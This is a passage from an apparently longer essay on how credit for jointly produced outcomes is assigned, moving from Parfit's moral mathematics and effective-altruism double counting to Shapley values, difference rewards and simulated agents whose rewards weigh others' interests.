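Judging people by their marginal contributions seems to excuse too much when several people cause the same harm. In another of Parfit's cases, X and Y shoot someone at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed the victim. Given that the other shoots, neither person's shot makes a difference. Parfit accepts that neither of them harms the victim in his sense, but he thinks both act wrongly, because an act can be wrong as one of a set of acts that together cause harm. He calls it a mistake to consider only the effects of single acts.

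This requires a way to decide whose acts belong to the set. Parfit picks the smallest group of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. For the shooting, that is X and Y. X, Y and Fred Astaire would also have prevented it if they had all acted differently, but that group isn't the smallest, so Astaire is excluded.

If five people stand on the platform when four are enough, there is no single smallest group, because the rescue fails if any of the ten possible pairs stays away. Parfit therefore adds that nobody has a moral reason to join a group that will help others if they believe it is already large enough.

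Parfit illustrates this with a cart that carries water to thirsty men in the desert. A thousand people have each poured in a pint, and the cart is full when someone arrives with one more. If the latecomer adds it anyway, the cart overflows, and it becomes true of each of the others that the men would have had just as much water without their pint. Parfit answers that we should look at what people had reason to believe when they acted. The first thousand had no reason to expect another pint, while the latecomer could see that the cart was full.

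*The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) describes two objections to Parfit's argument that consequentialists make a mistake when they consider only the effects of single acts. Frank Jackson denies that this is a mistake. Ben Eggleston agrees that it is, but argues that Parfit's reason commits him to the view that merely taking part can matter morally. Eggleston says this conflicts with Parfit's rejection of the share-of-the-total view.

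Parfit can partly answer Eggleston, because the latecomer would be taking part and still has no reason to add the pint. But Parfit's restriction on groups that are too large applies only to benefits. If X knows that Y is about to shoot, X's shot is as superfluous as the extra pint, yet Parfit condemns it. He needs a reason to treat superfluous harm differently from superfluous help, and marginal effects can't provide one because they are zero in both cases.

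How to credit a gain that several agents produce together remains an open question. In *Doing Wrong with Others*, Baum (2025) takes up Regan's question of whether people who all act rightly are guaranteed to get the best results they could achieve together. His opening example is the German government's 2022 appeal to households to save gas after Russia invaded Ukraine, which critics dismissed because one household's saving is so small. Baum argues that a revised form of act-consequentialism can give this guarantee in a broad class of cases. He thinks it can't in other important cases, but he doesn't regard this as fatal to the theory.

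### Charities that count the same donation

Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited money and time, have had a practical version of this debate. *Triple counting impact in EA* (Joey, 2018) begins with a story about the World Health Organization in the 1990s. Separate groups estimated the deaths from separate diseases, and a staff member found that the figures for the four biggest killers in one poor country added up to more than the total number of deaths there.

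Joey feared that charities were making a similar mistake. Someone might hear of effective altruism through one organisation, sign giving pledges with two others, and donate $1,000 on the advice of a fourth. If each organisation spent $500 reaching this donor and counted the whole donation, each would report $2 raised for every $1 spent. Together they would have spent $2,000 to raise $1,000. Joey suggested that organisations publish their methods and make them more alike, and that outsiders evaluate the results.

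*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* defends giving each organisation full credit for the gain and argues that the mistake lies in adding the credits together. One organisation's impact is the difference between the actual world and a world that lacks only that organisation, while the organisations' joint impact is the difference between the actual world and a world that lacks all of them. Because these are different comparisons, the individual impacts need not add up to the joint impact.

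This arithmetic is right, but a donor still has to know which comparison to use. A commenter on Joey's post imagined one organisation spending $6 on research and another spending $6 on publicising it. Together they raise $10 in donations, but only if both do their part. Paying $6 for the publicity is worthwhile if the research will happen anyway, but paying $12 for both is not worthwhile if both are still undecided.

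Another commenter described two donors, Anna and Bob, who have $600 each. If both fund outreach, they persuade a third person to give $1,000 to an effective charity. If both give to the charity directly, it gets $1,200. If only one gives directly, the charity gets $600, because outreach works only if both fund it. Anna and Bob are therefore in a Hi-Lo game, and they can't use marginal contributions to decide between the two plans.

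A commenter from 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, thought such cases were uncommon. The organisation rarely claimed more than 30% of the impact of a person's career change, partly because it assumed that many people would have made the same change a few years later. When others would have filled the gap, each marginal contribution is smaller, so double counting is less likely to make the contributions add up to more than the total gain. But this doesn't show how to choose when two organisations do depend on each other.

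Sempere proposed that donors maximise their Shapley values instead. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P needs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good, while projects Q and R each need $1,000 and produce 10 units. If both donors are giving to P, each has a marginal contribution of 15, which is more than the 10 from Q or R, so neither switches. But their Shapley values from P are 7.5 each. If they compare these with 10, Alice funds Q, Bob funds R, and the total rises from 15 to 20.

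Sempere also claims that agents who each maximise their Shapley value per dollar will maximise total cost-effectiveness. The informal proof treats every dollar as an agent and funds projects in descending order of Shapley value per dollar. This can fail when a project is useless unless fully funded. Suppose a $2 project is worth 12, a $1 project is worth 8, and there is $2 to spend. The rule funds the $1 project first because it yields 8 per dollar, compared with 6 for the $2 project. The remaining dollar can't fund the $2 project, so the total value is 8 instead of 12.

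The rule can also mislead Alice if Bob has already given his $1,000 to P and can't get it back. She can complete P and produce 15, or fund Q and produce 10 while P stays unfinished, but the rule compares 7.5 with 10 and favours Q. Someone who uses Shapley values could avoid this mistake by treating Bob's payment as part of the background and Alice as the only agent still deciding. Her Shapley value then equals her marginal contribution, 15. However, donors who deal with one another every year may not want to treat all past payments this way. If Bob learns that Alice always completes whatever he starts, he can start his favourite projects and rely on her money to finish them.

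We can take the acts of others as given and still allow that they would have acted differently if the agent had not acted. Suppose the Against Malaria Foundation spent $1 million on bednets. If it had not, Britain's aid department would have spent $500,000 on them, but the department instead spent that money on something half as valuable. If we hold the department's spending fixed, the foundation's marginal contribution is $1 million. If we allow for the department's response, the contribution is $1 million − $500,000 + $250,000 = $750,000. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* recommends allowing for the response.

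People can easily discount an effect twice when they estimate the value of a vote. Suppose a candidate's victory would be worth $10 billion, the winner gets ten million votes, and a voter has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the result. The expected marginal benefit of voting is then $1,000. Dividing the benefit equally among the winner's supporters also gives $1,000 each. If we multiply that share by the chance of being decisive, we get a hundredth of a cent, and voting looks pointless. The same post uses a calculation like this to argue against dividing credit, but a commenter replied that one should use either the Shapley value or the probability, not both.

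### How much the calculations need to know

Past marginal contributions can be a poor guide to future ones. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, describe a farmer whose field contains heavy rocks that each take two people to move. The first worker she hires moves nothing. If she concludes that the next worker will also move nothing, she hires nobody else and the rocks stay in the field.

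Côté and Steuwer criticize charity evaluators for assuming that the next dollar will achieve about as much as the last one. The assumption is reasonable for bednets but not for campaigns against harmful customs that families follow because other families do. Footbinding lasted for a thousand years and then ended within a generation once a large enough minority had stopped. Money spent just before such a turning point may look wasted even though it helps bring about the change.

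They see the Shapley value as a solution in principle, but think it needs far more information than anyone has about aid. A full calculation requires the value of every possible group. Twenty agents can form over a million groups, and each further agent doubles the number. Sempere acknowledges the problem and notes that analysts can approximate the result by sampling groups.

The Shapley value also depends on who counts as an agent, which sampling does not settle. In another of Sempere's examples, a state government in India runs a vaccination programme, and a charity's reminders lead 500,000 more people to get vaccinated. If the government counts as one agent, the charity's Shapley value is half of the extra vaccinations, or 250,000. If it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity gets one eleventh, or about 45,000. The reminders cost $100,000, so the cost per credited vaccination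 rises from $0.40 to $2.20, although only the description of the government has changed. The charity's marginal contribution is 500,000 under either description.

### Difference rewards for learning agents

Credits that add up to more than the total need not be a problem for designers of learning agents. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and comes to favour the actions that bring higher rewards. If every program in a team receives the group's total as its reward, they all pursue the same goal, but each program's reward depends mostly on what the others did.

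Around 2000, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, then at NASA, developed a remedy now known as *difference rewards*. Let G be the group's total and a the list of everyone's actions. Agent i's reward is

Dᵢ = G(a) − G(a with i's action replaced by a default),

where the default is a fixed action, such as doing nothing. In the original warehouse example, let A's default be keeping to its own equipment, which gives a total of 14. A's reward is then 17 − 14 = 3 for sharing, 13 − 14 = −1 for borrowing and 0 for keeping.

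The subtracted total doesn't depend on what agent i actually does, so if the agent changes its action while the others keep theirs, its reward changes by exactly as much as the group's total. The subtraction also removes noise. Suppose forty other agents work in the same building, and their output varies by 50 points from day to day. If A's reward were the overall total, A might borrow on a good day, share on a bad day, and conclude that borrowing was better. Under difference rewards, any output that A's action doesn't affect appears in both totals and cancels out.

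If the default is doing nothing, A and B would each get a reward of 12 for the ramp. The rewards would total 24, although the ramp is worth only 12. This would be a problem if they were wages paid out of that gain. But rewards used only for training don't have to be paid out, so they don't have to add up to the ramp's value.

Difference rewards do not solve the problem of simultaneous changes. Suppose the three agents with the crate learn from difference rewards and all start by moving it. Each finds that switching to the other job would raise its reward from 0 to 3. If one switches before the others, the total rises to 15 and no agent gains by changing again. If all three switch at once, the total falls to 9. An agent that then returns to the crate alone can't move it, so the total falls to 6 and its own reward falls from 3 to 0.

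In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues published a related method called counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients. It replaces the fixed default with an average over all the agent's possible actions, weighted by how likely the agent currently is to take each one. If A is equally likely to keep, borrow or share, the average of 14, 13 and 17 is about 14.7, so sharing scores about 2.3 and borrowing about −1.7. The totals for the actions A didn't take come from a learned estimate, so the designer doesn't have to rerun the simulation for each one.

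The method still holds the other agents' actions fixed while it evaluates A's. If all three agents have left the crate, two of them would have to return together to raise the total from 9 to 15. Neither would learn that returning is worthwhile unless the other happened to return at the same time.

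## Simulated agents that weigh the interests of others

Difference rewards train every agent in a team to raise the group's total. Other designers have varied how much weight simulated agents give to the interests of the rest of their group and compared the results. The designer of a simulation decides what counts as a payoff and can measure it directly, for example as land burned, income earned or steps taken.

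### Fire chiefs with too few bulldozers

Hogg and Jennings ran their fire chiefs in Phoenix, an existing firefighting simulator. Six chiefs each guarded one region of a park with one, two or three bulldozers, and no single fire needed more than three. Each run had two to six fires in randomly generated conditions. Hogg and Jennings measured the land lost, averaged it over 12 runs, and compared five types of chief:

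| Type | Weight on own utility | Weight on the others' utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1 | 0 |
| Mostly selfish | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mostly social | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Selfless | 0 | 1 |

Selfish chiefs asked for bulldozers but never lent any. Selfless chiefs lent whenever they could but did not ask.

When all six chiefs were the same type, the park lost the least land under balanced chiefs. Selfless chiefs did worse because they missed chances to borrow bulldozers that others could spare. They still did better than selfish chiefs, who wasted time on requests that other selfish chiefs were bound to refuse. The type of chief made less difference to the results when bulldozers were plentiful.

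Balanced chiefs unsurprisingly came first, since Hogg and Jennings scored the system by the land lost in the whole park, and a balanced chief chooses the option with the best estimated total for the whole park. If its estimates were perfect, no other weights could do better on any single decision. The result therefore doesn't show that equal weights are right. With a different score, such as the land lost in the worst-hit region, another rule might have won. The experiment does show that rough estimates and slow replies didn't cancel the advantage of balanced chiefs in Phoenix.

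Hogg and Jennings were surprised that a mostly social chief lost a lot of its own land when bulldozers were scarce, though they had already offered an explanation in 1999. An extra bulldozer is so valuable in a shortage that even a mostly social chief asks for one, but the others can't spare theirs, and the fire spreads while the chief waits for an answer.

This explanation seems incomplete. Under the formula, a mostly social chief should ask only if it expects to gain more than three times what the lender would lose, while a balanced chief should ask whenever it expects to gain more than the lender would lose. A mostly social chief should also be more willing to lend. The delays should therefore have hurt balanced chiefs at least as much as mostly social ones, yet balanced chiefs did well.

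Part of the answer may be how Hogg and Jennings measured individual performance. Their individual figures come from one sample chief, while the park's figures add up the losses of all six. If all the chiefs are of one type, the park's loss is six times the average chief's loss, so the park can't do well if the average chief does badly. Yet the park's total losses were generally low with mostly social chiefs. If runs averaged four fires, spread evenly over the regions, the sample chief would have fought only about eight fires in 12 runs, and a few bad fires could have distorted its average.

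### Selfish agents in a helpful group

Hogg and Jennings then made about 25%, 50% or 75% of the chiefs selfish and the rest either selfless or balanced. As the share of selfish chiefs rose, each of the other chiefs lost more land. Selfless chiefs suffered more than balanced ones because they gave away bulldozers they needed, while balanced chiefs kept a bulldozer when they could gain enough from it.

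The park's total loss rose steadily as selfish chiefs joined balanced ones, but adding a few selfish chiefs to a selfless group reduced the loss. In a group of only selfless chiefs, bulldozers sat idle because nobody asked for them. When a few selfish chiefs asked, the selfless ones agreed, and some of the bulldozers moved to where there was a fire. With more selfish chiefs, fewer lenders were left and the total loss rose again.

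In *Effects of different interaction attitudes on a multi-agent system performance*, Amedeo Cesta and Maria Miceli (1996) compared solitary, parasitic, selfish and social agents. They found that the social agents, which both gave and sought help, could tolerate exploiters without serious danger to the whole system. In *Help Under Risky Conditions* (1996), they varied the resources available, the threshold at which agents gave help, and the mix of exploiters and social agents. The social strategy held up in most of these conditions.

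Hogg and Jennings consider their results consistent with this work, in which exploiters also reduced the system's performance, especially when resources were scarce. A group can therefore survive exploiters but still be worse off. Cesta and Miceli (2001), in *Coexisting agents*, added that the danger from exploiters depends on both their strategy and the environment, so designers can't assume that one proportion of exploiters is safe for every system.

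A balanced chief with fixed weights will keep lending to a colleague who never returns a favour, as long as the colleague's estimated gain is large enough. In *Believing others*, the computer scientist Sandip Sen describes a policy for long-term interactions that makes agents' cooperation depend on reciprocity. The policy improves both individual and group performance in the long run, although selfish agents can still exploit reciprocating agents in the short run.

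### Concern that changes with circumstances

Hogg and Jennings tested their controller, which adjusts a chief's weights to its circumstances. They compared it with selfish chiefs, the worst of the fixed types, and balanced chiefs, the best. The chief they measured lost less land with the controller, whether it had one, two or three bulldozers, and in some settings the improvement was almost 50%. The park as a whole also lost less land.

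Hogg and Jennings attribute part of the gain to the time the controller saves by leaving some colleagues out of the calculation. A balanced chief that kept equal weights but considered fewer colleagues might have done nearly as well. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of varying the weights from the effect of considering fewer colleagues, so it gives only weak evidence that variable weights are better than fixed ones.

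Hogg and Jennings next let chiefs learn from their requests. Each chief scored every colleague by how much land requests to that colleague had saved, and usually asked those with high scores. These chiefs lost even less land. Chiefs that adjusted their scores quickly did better than those that adjusted them slowly, particularly when each chief had one bulldozer. Trying other colleagues occasionally helped slightly, but doing so often hurt, partly because bulldozers from distant regions arrived after the fire had spread. A single learner among selfish chiefs gained little because it could only learn to stop asking.

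The learning chiefs used their experience to decide whom to ask for help and whom to include in their calculations, so they could leave out a colleague that had often refused to help. They learned who was useful to them but did not learn how much anyone's land mattered.

Agents can also adjust their willingness to help based on their own success. Frasheri, Cürüklü and Ekström simulated agents that became more willing to assist others after completing more tasks than a set threshold, and less willing after completing fewer. Agents completed more tasks when they were willing to help, but only if the need for help was low.

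### Lorries and brownie points

Kalenka and Jennings tested their socially responsible rule in a simulated warehouse where agents unload lorries, and concluded that it lets both the individual agent and the whole system perform well. *Socially Conscious Decision-Making* (Glass and Grosz, 2003) points out that the rules in that test were specific to the task and that Kalenka and Jennings did not vary the environment. The test therefore doesn't show whether the rule would work as well under other conditions.

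While Kalenka and Jennings asked whether agents would help one another, Glass and Grosz asked whether agents would keep a commitment to their team when they could earn more elsewhere. Their simulator, SPIRE, used settings based on conversations with people who maintain computer networks. In the basic version, twelve agents shared 400 tasks a week for a year, each worth between 5 and 100 points. The agents also got 250 to 350 outside offers a week, which conflicted with the team's tasks but were worth more on average.

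If an agent took an outside offer, a colleague did its task if a suitable one was free. Otherwise, the task went undone. The whole team shared the resulting loss equally, so the agent that caused it bore only a twelfth. That agent also dropped in the team's ranking and received less valuable tasks in later weeks.

Glass and Grosz added a private score of *brownie points*, which rise when an agent keeps its commitment and fall when it doesn't. If the agent has B points, its task is worth t and the outside offer is worth g, then

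- keeping the task gives a score of B + g/t;
- taking the offer gives a score of B − t²/g.

Suppose an agent with 100 points has a task worth 20 and an offer worth 40. Its score rises to 102 if it keeps the task and falls to 90 if it takes the offer.

Brownie points and income are in different units, so Glass and Grosz divide each figure by the larger of its two possible values to let the agent compare them. If the agent expects to earn 200 in total by taking the offer and 190 by staying, its income counts as 1 for taking the offer and 0.95 for staying, and its brownie points count as 0.88 and 1. With a weight of w on brownie points and 1 − w on income, taking the offer is worth (1 − w) + 0.88w and staying is worth 0.95(1 − w) + w. The agent takes the offer if w is below about 0.3.

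Brownie points measure loyalty rather than effects on others. An agent loses the same number of points for dropping a task whether or not a colleague can take over, although the team loses more when nobody can. The score is therefore closer to a commitment, in Amartya Sen's sense, than to a social utility function.

In the basic version, the team's income from its own tasks rose steadily with the weight on brownie points. The agents' total income, including outside offers, was highest at a weight of 0.3, though the results for a few nearby weights were within the margin of error. Glass and Grosz had expected the best weight to be close to 1, but very loyal agents turned down some offers worth more than the team would have lost.

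Moderate loyalty was best only for the busiest team that Glass and Grosz tested, which had ten simultaneous tasks. When they reduced the number of tasks to six or two, total income stayed about the same over a wide range of weights above zero and appeared to be highest at zero.

They still advise against a weight of zero, because agents then abandon many more tasks and the team earns least from its own work. Someone who cares only about total income has no reason to follow this advice. It makes sense if the network must also keep running, but then total income is an incomplete measure of success.

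Loyalty also depended on whether the agents knew when the team would break up. Agents that knew it would end after 52 weeks abandoned more and more tasks as that date approached, because a lower rank had little time left to hurt them. In the last week, they abandoned nearly three times as many tasks as agents with no known end date. Glass and Grosz recommend that designers keep the end date from the agents.

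Earlier SPIRE experiments tested teams of mixed loyalty. Less responsible agents earned slightly more than their responsible colleagues, who bore part of the cost of the abandoned tasks. But a team of only responsible agents did better than a team of only irresponsible ones. This pattern matches a prisoner's dilemma, though the later results for less busy teams suggest that it doesn't hold under all conditions.

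### Leaving the kitchen usable

Glass and Grosz's agents follow a rule their designers wrote. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) instead uses reinforcement learning to train an agent that shares a place with others, like a student in a shared kitchen. After the agent finishes its task, others use the place in whatever state it left.

Let r₁ be the agent's ordinary reward, and let V(s) be the total reward that a later user can expect if the agent leaves the place in state s. The considerate agent gets α₁ × r₁ at each step, and the last step adds

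γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s),

where the sum runs over the possible functions V, and P(V) is the probability that V is the right one. The *caring coefficients* α₁ and α₂ are the weights on the agent's own reward and on the later users' rewards. The discount factor γ reduces the value of rewards that come later. Without discounting, this is a weighted sum of the agent's own return and its estimate of what others will get.

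Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues compared this agent with two others in a simulated kitchen. One ignored later users. The other, based on earlier work by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, considered future tasks but assumed it would do them itself. The first number in each cell is the agent's extra steps, and the second is the next user's.

| The agent considers | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
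|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own task | 0, next user fails | 0, next user fails | 0, next user fails | 0, 0 |
| Future tasks, as if it did them itself | 1, 0 | 1, next user fails | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| The next user's own prospects | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In the salad case, the agent only needs to close the fridge so that the remaining food doesn't spoil. In the peanut case, the next user has an allergy, so the agent needs to disinfect the kitchen, which takes two steps rather than the one needed for ordinary cleaning. An agent that imagines itself as the next user only cleans, because it has no allergy. In the salt case, the agent is tall and puts the salt on a high shelf, so the shorter next user needs an extra step to reach it. In the cookie case, the agent turns on the oven in advance, which saves the next user two steps.

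An agent can badly misjudge someone else's interests by imagining itself in their place, as the peanut and salt cases show. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues describe an algorithm by Bart Bussmann and colleagues, *Empathetic Q-learning*, that estimates another agent's reward in this way and so has to assume that the two agents want some of the same things. The considerate agent in the kitchen did better, but only because its designers had told it exactly what the next user wanted and could do. The experiment doesn't show how an agent could get this information itself.

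### How much to care, and about whom

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues next varied α₂ in a small world where agents need a key to enter a factory and make a box. When α₂ was zero, the first agent left with the key, so the second could not make its box. With a small positive weight, the first agent returned the key at little or no loss to itself. At larger weights, it also carried materials to the factory for the second agent, and the two agents' average reward fell.

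This fall follows from the weights. When α₁ and α₂ are both 1, with accurate estimates and no discounting, the first agent maximises the sum of the two returns, so increasing α₂ further cannot raise their average. If α₂ is 3, the agent will give up 2 points to get 1 for the other, which lowers the sum. As with the balanced fire chiefs, equal weights are best here because the average reward counts both agents equally.

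The weights can also differ between people. In another experiment, three agents walk to the same exit one after another. The second owns a garden on the shortest path and loses 20 points if someone walks through it. The first agent cares equally about itself and the third agent. If it gives the garden's owner no weight, it walks through the garden. With a weight of 1, it walks around. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces the third agent to take a longer path. The fence lowers the group's total because it saves the owner only 20 points, but the first agent counts those 20 points as 200.

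A designer also has to decide how to combine the later users' prospects. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tried three ways in a room where six agents each want to play with a doll. The first agent has to leave the doll somewhere for the others:

- If it maximises their average prospects, it leaves the doll close to most of them.
- If it considers only the worst-off agent, it leaves the doll where the most distant agent has the shortest walk.
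- If it gets a penalty for making anyone worse off than at the start but no reward for making anyone better off, it leaves the doll where it found it.

The third version uses the initial state as a baseline, so it treats whoever happened to start near the doll as entitled to stay near it. Jennings and Campos's principle of social rationality depends similarly on the baseline.

An agent that knows little about what others value can still keep their options open. In one version, the agent gets more reward the more likely it is that the next user can start its task. In one simulation, five other agents might need the key to a mail room, but some of them can't enter every room. With a weight of 1 on the others, the agent left the key in a nearby room that two of the five could enter. With a weight of 5, it chose a room open to four, and with a weight of 25, it walked to the common area, which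 all five could use. This method requires less information than estimating everyone's rewards, but it gives a trivial errand the same weight as an urgent one.

Adding the others' prospects only at the end can also lead the agent to prefer never to finish, if finishing would bring a large penalty for the effects on others. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen under an optimal policy if every step brings a negative reward, rewards aren't discounted and some policy is certain to finish. An agent that went on forever would then accumulate unlimited negative reward to avoid a limited penalty.

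They also warn that inaccurate estimates of what others want could make the agent harm them. Different agents' rewards may be on very different scales. A designer can try to correct for this with the caring coefficients, but must first decide how to compare one agent's rewards with another's. A negative coefficient would produce an agent that deliberately makes others worse off.

The later users in these experiments follow fixed policies, so they can't learn to take advantage of a considerate agent. The mixed groups in Phoenix and SPIRE provide better evidence about that risk.

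### Social preferences in groups of learners

In 2018, Edward Hughes and colleagues built Fehr and Schmidt's aversion to inequality into the rewards of a group of agents that learn together. Because the agents earned rewards at different times, each compared running averages instead of single rewards. Guilt, the penalty for being ahead of others, helped in a game where apples grow only if someone cleans a river. An agent that picks apples while others clean gets ahead immediately, so the penalty comes long before the apples run out.

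In 2020, Kevin McKee and colleagues gave agents different *social value orientations*, a term from psychology for how people weigh their own outcomes against those of others. They found that agents trained in mixed populations tended to learn more effective and more widely applicable behaviour than agents trained among others with similar orientations.

In more recent work, such preferences can vary with experience. *Human Influences on Decision Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Collins, 2025) describes simulated negotiators with fixed social value orientations that can temporarily give way to emotion. After poor results, a negotiator is more likely to act spitefully and try to get as far ahead of its opponent as possible. After good results, it is more likely to be passive and avoid inequality. Groups of these agents had significantly less inequality than groups whose orientations never changed.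 Lower inequality doesn't show that anyone was better off, because spite can reduce inequality by lowering the payoff of whoever is ahead.

In another study that Collins describes, agents searched for the resources they needed to survive, and penalised themselves when they could have helped another agent with little loss or risk to themselves but did not. They learned the best cooperative strategies from less experience than ordinary learners. Collins and his colleagues had designed the environment so that, under certain settings, sharing resources was better for both the individual and the group than pure selfishness or pure altruism. The result shows that the penalty can speed up learning in such settings, and Collins plans to test it in others.

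The designers also had to write environment-specific rules for when an agent should have helped. Collins hopes to replace these rules with *empowerment*, a measure of how much an agent can influence its future. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues point out that such a measure can be affected by things people have no interest in controlling. In *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, Woodgate instead builds principles from moral philosophy into artificial agents.

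Language models can learn social preferences in a similar way. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2025), Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi trained a small language model on repeated prisoner's dilemmas. One reward was the two players' total payoff, and another penalized the model for defecting against a player who had just cooperated. Some of the strategies the model learned carried over to other simple games.

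To reward agents for the total payoff, a designer needs both players' payoffs in a common unit, which the table for a prisoner's dilemma provides. Penalizing defection requires only a record of each player's actions, but someone still has to decide which actions count as cooperation. That is easy when the game has two labelled moves and harder in a warehouse, where one agent might classify borrowing an idle forklift as cooperative and another might not.
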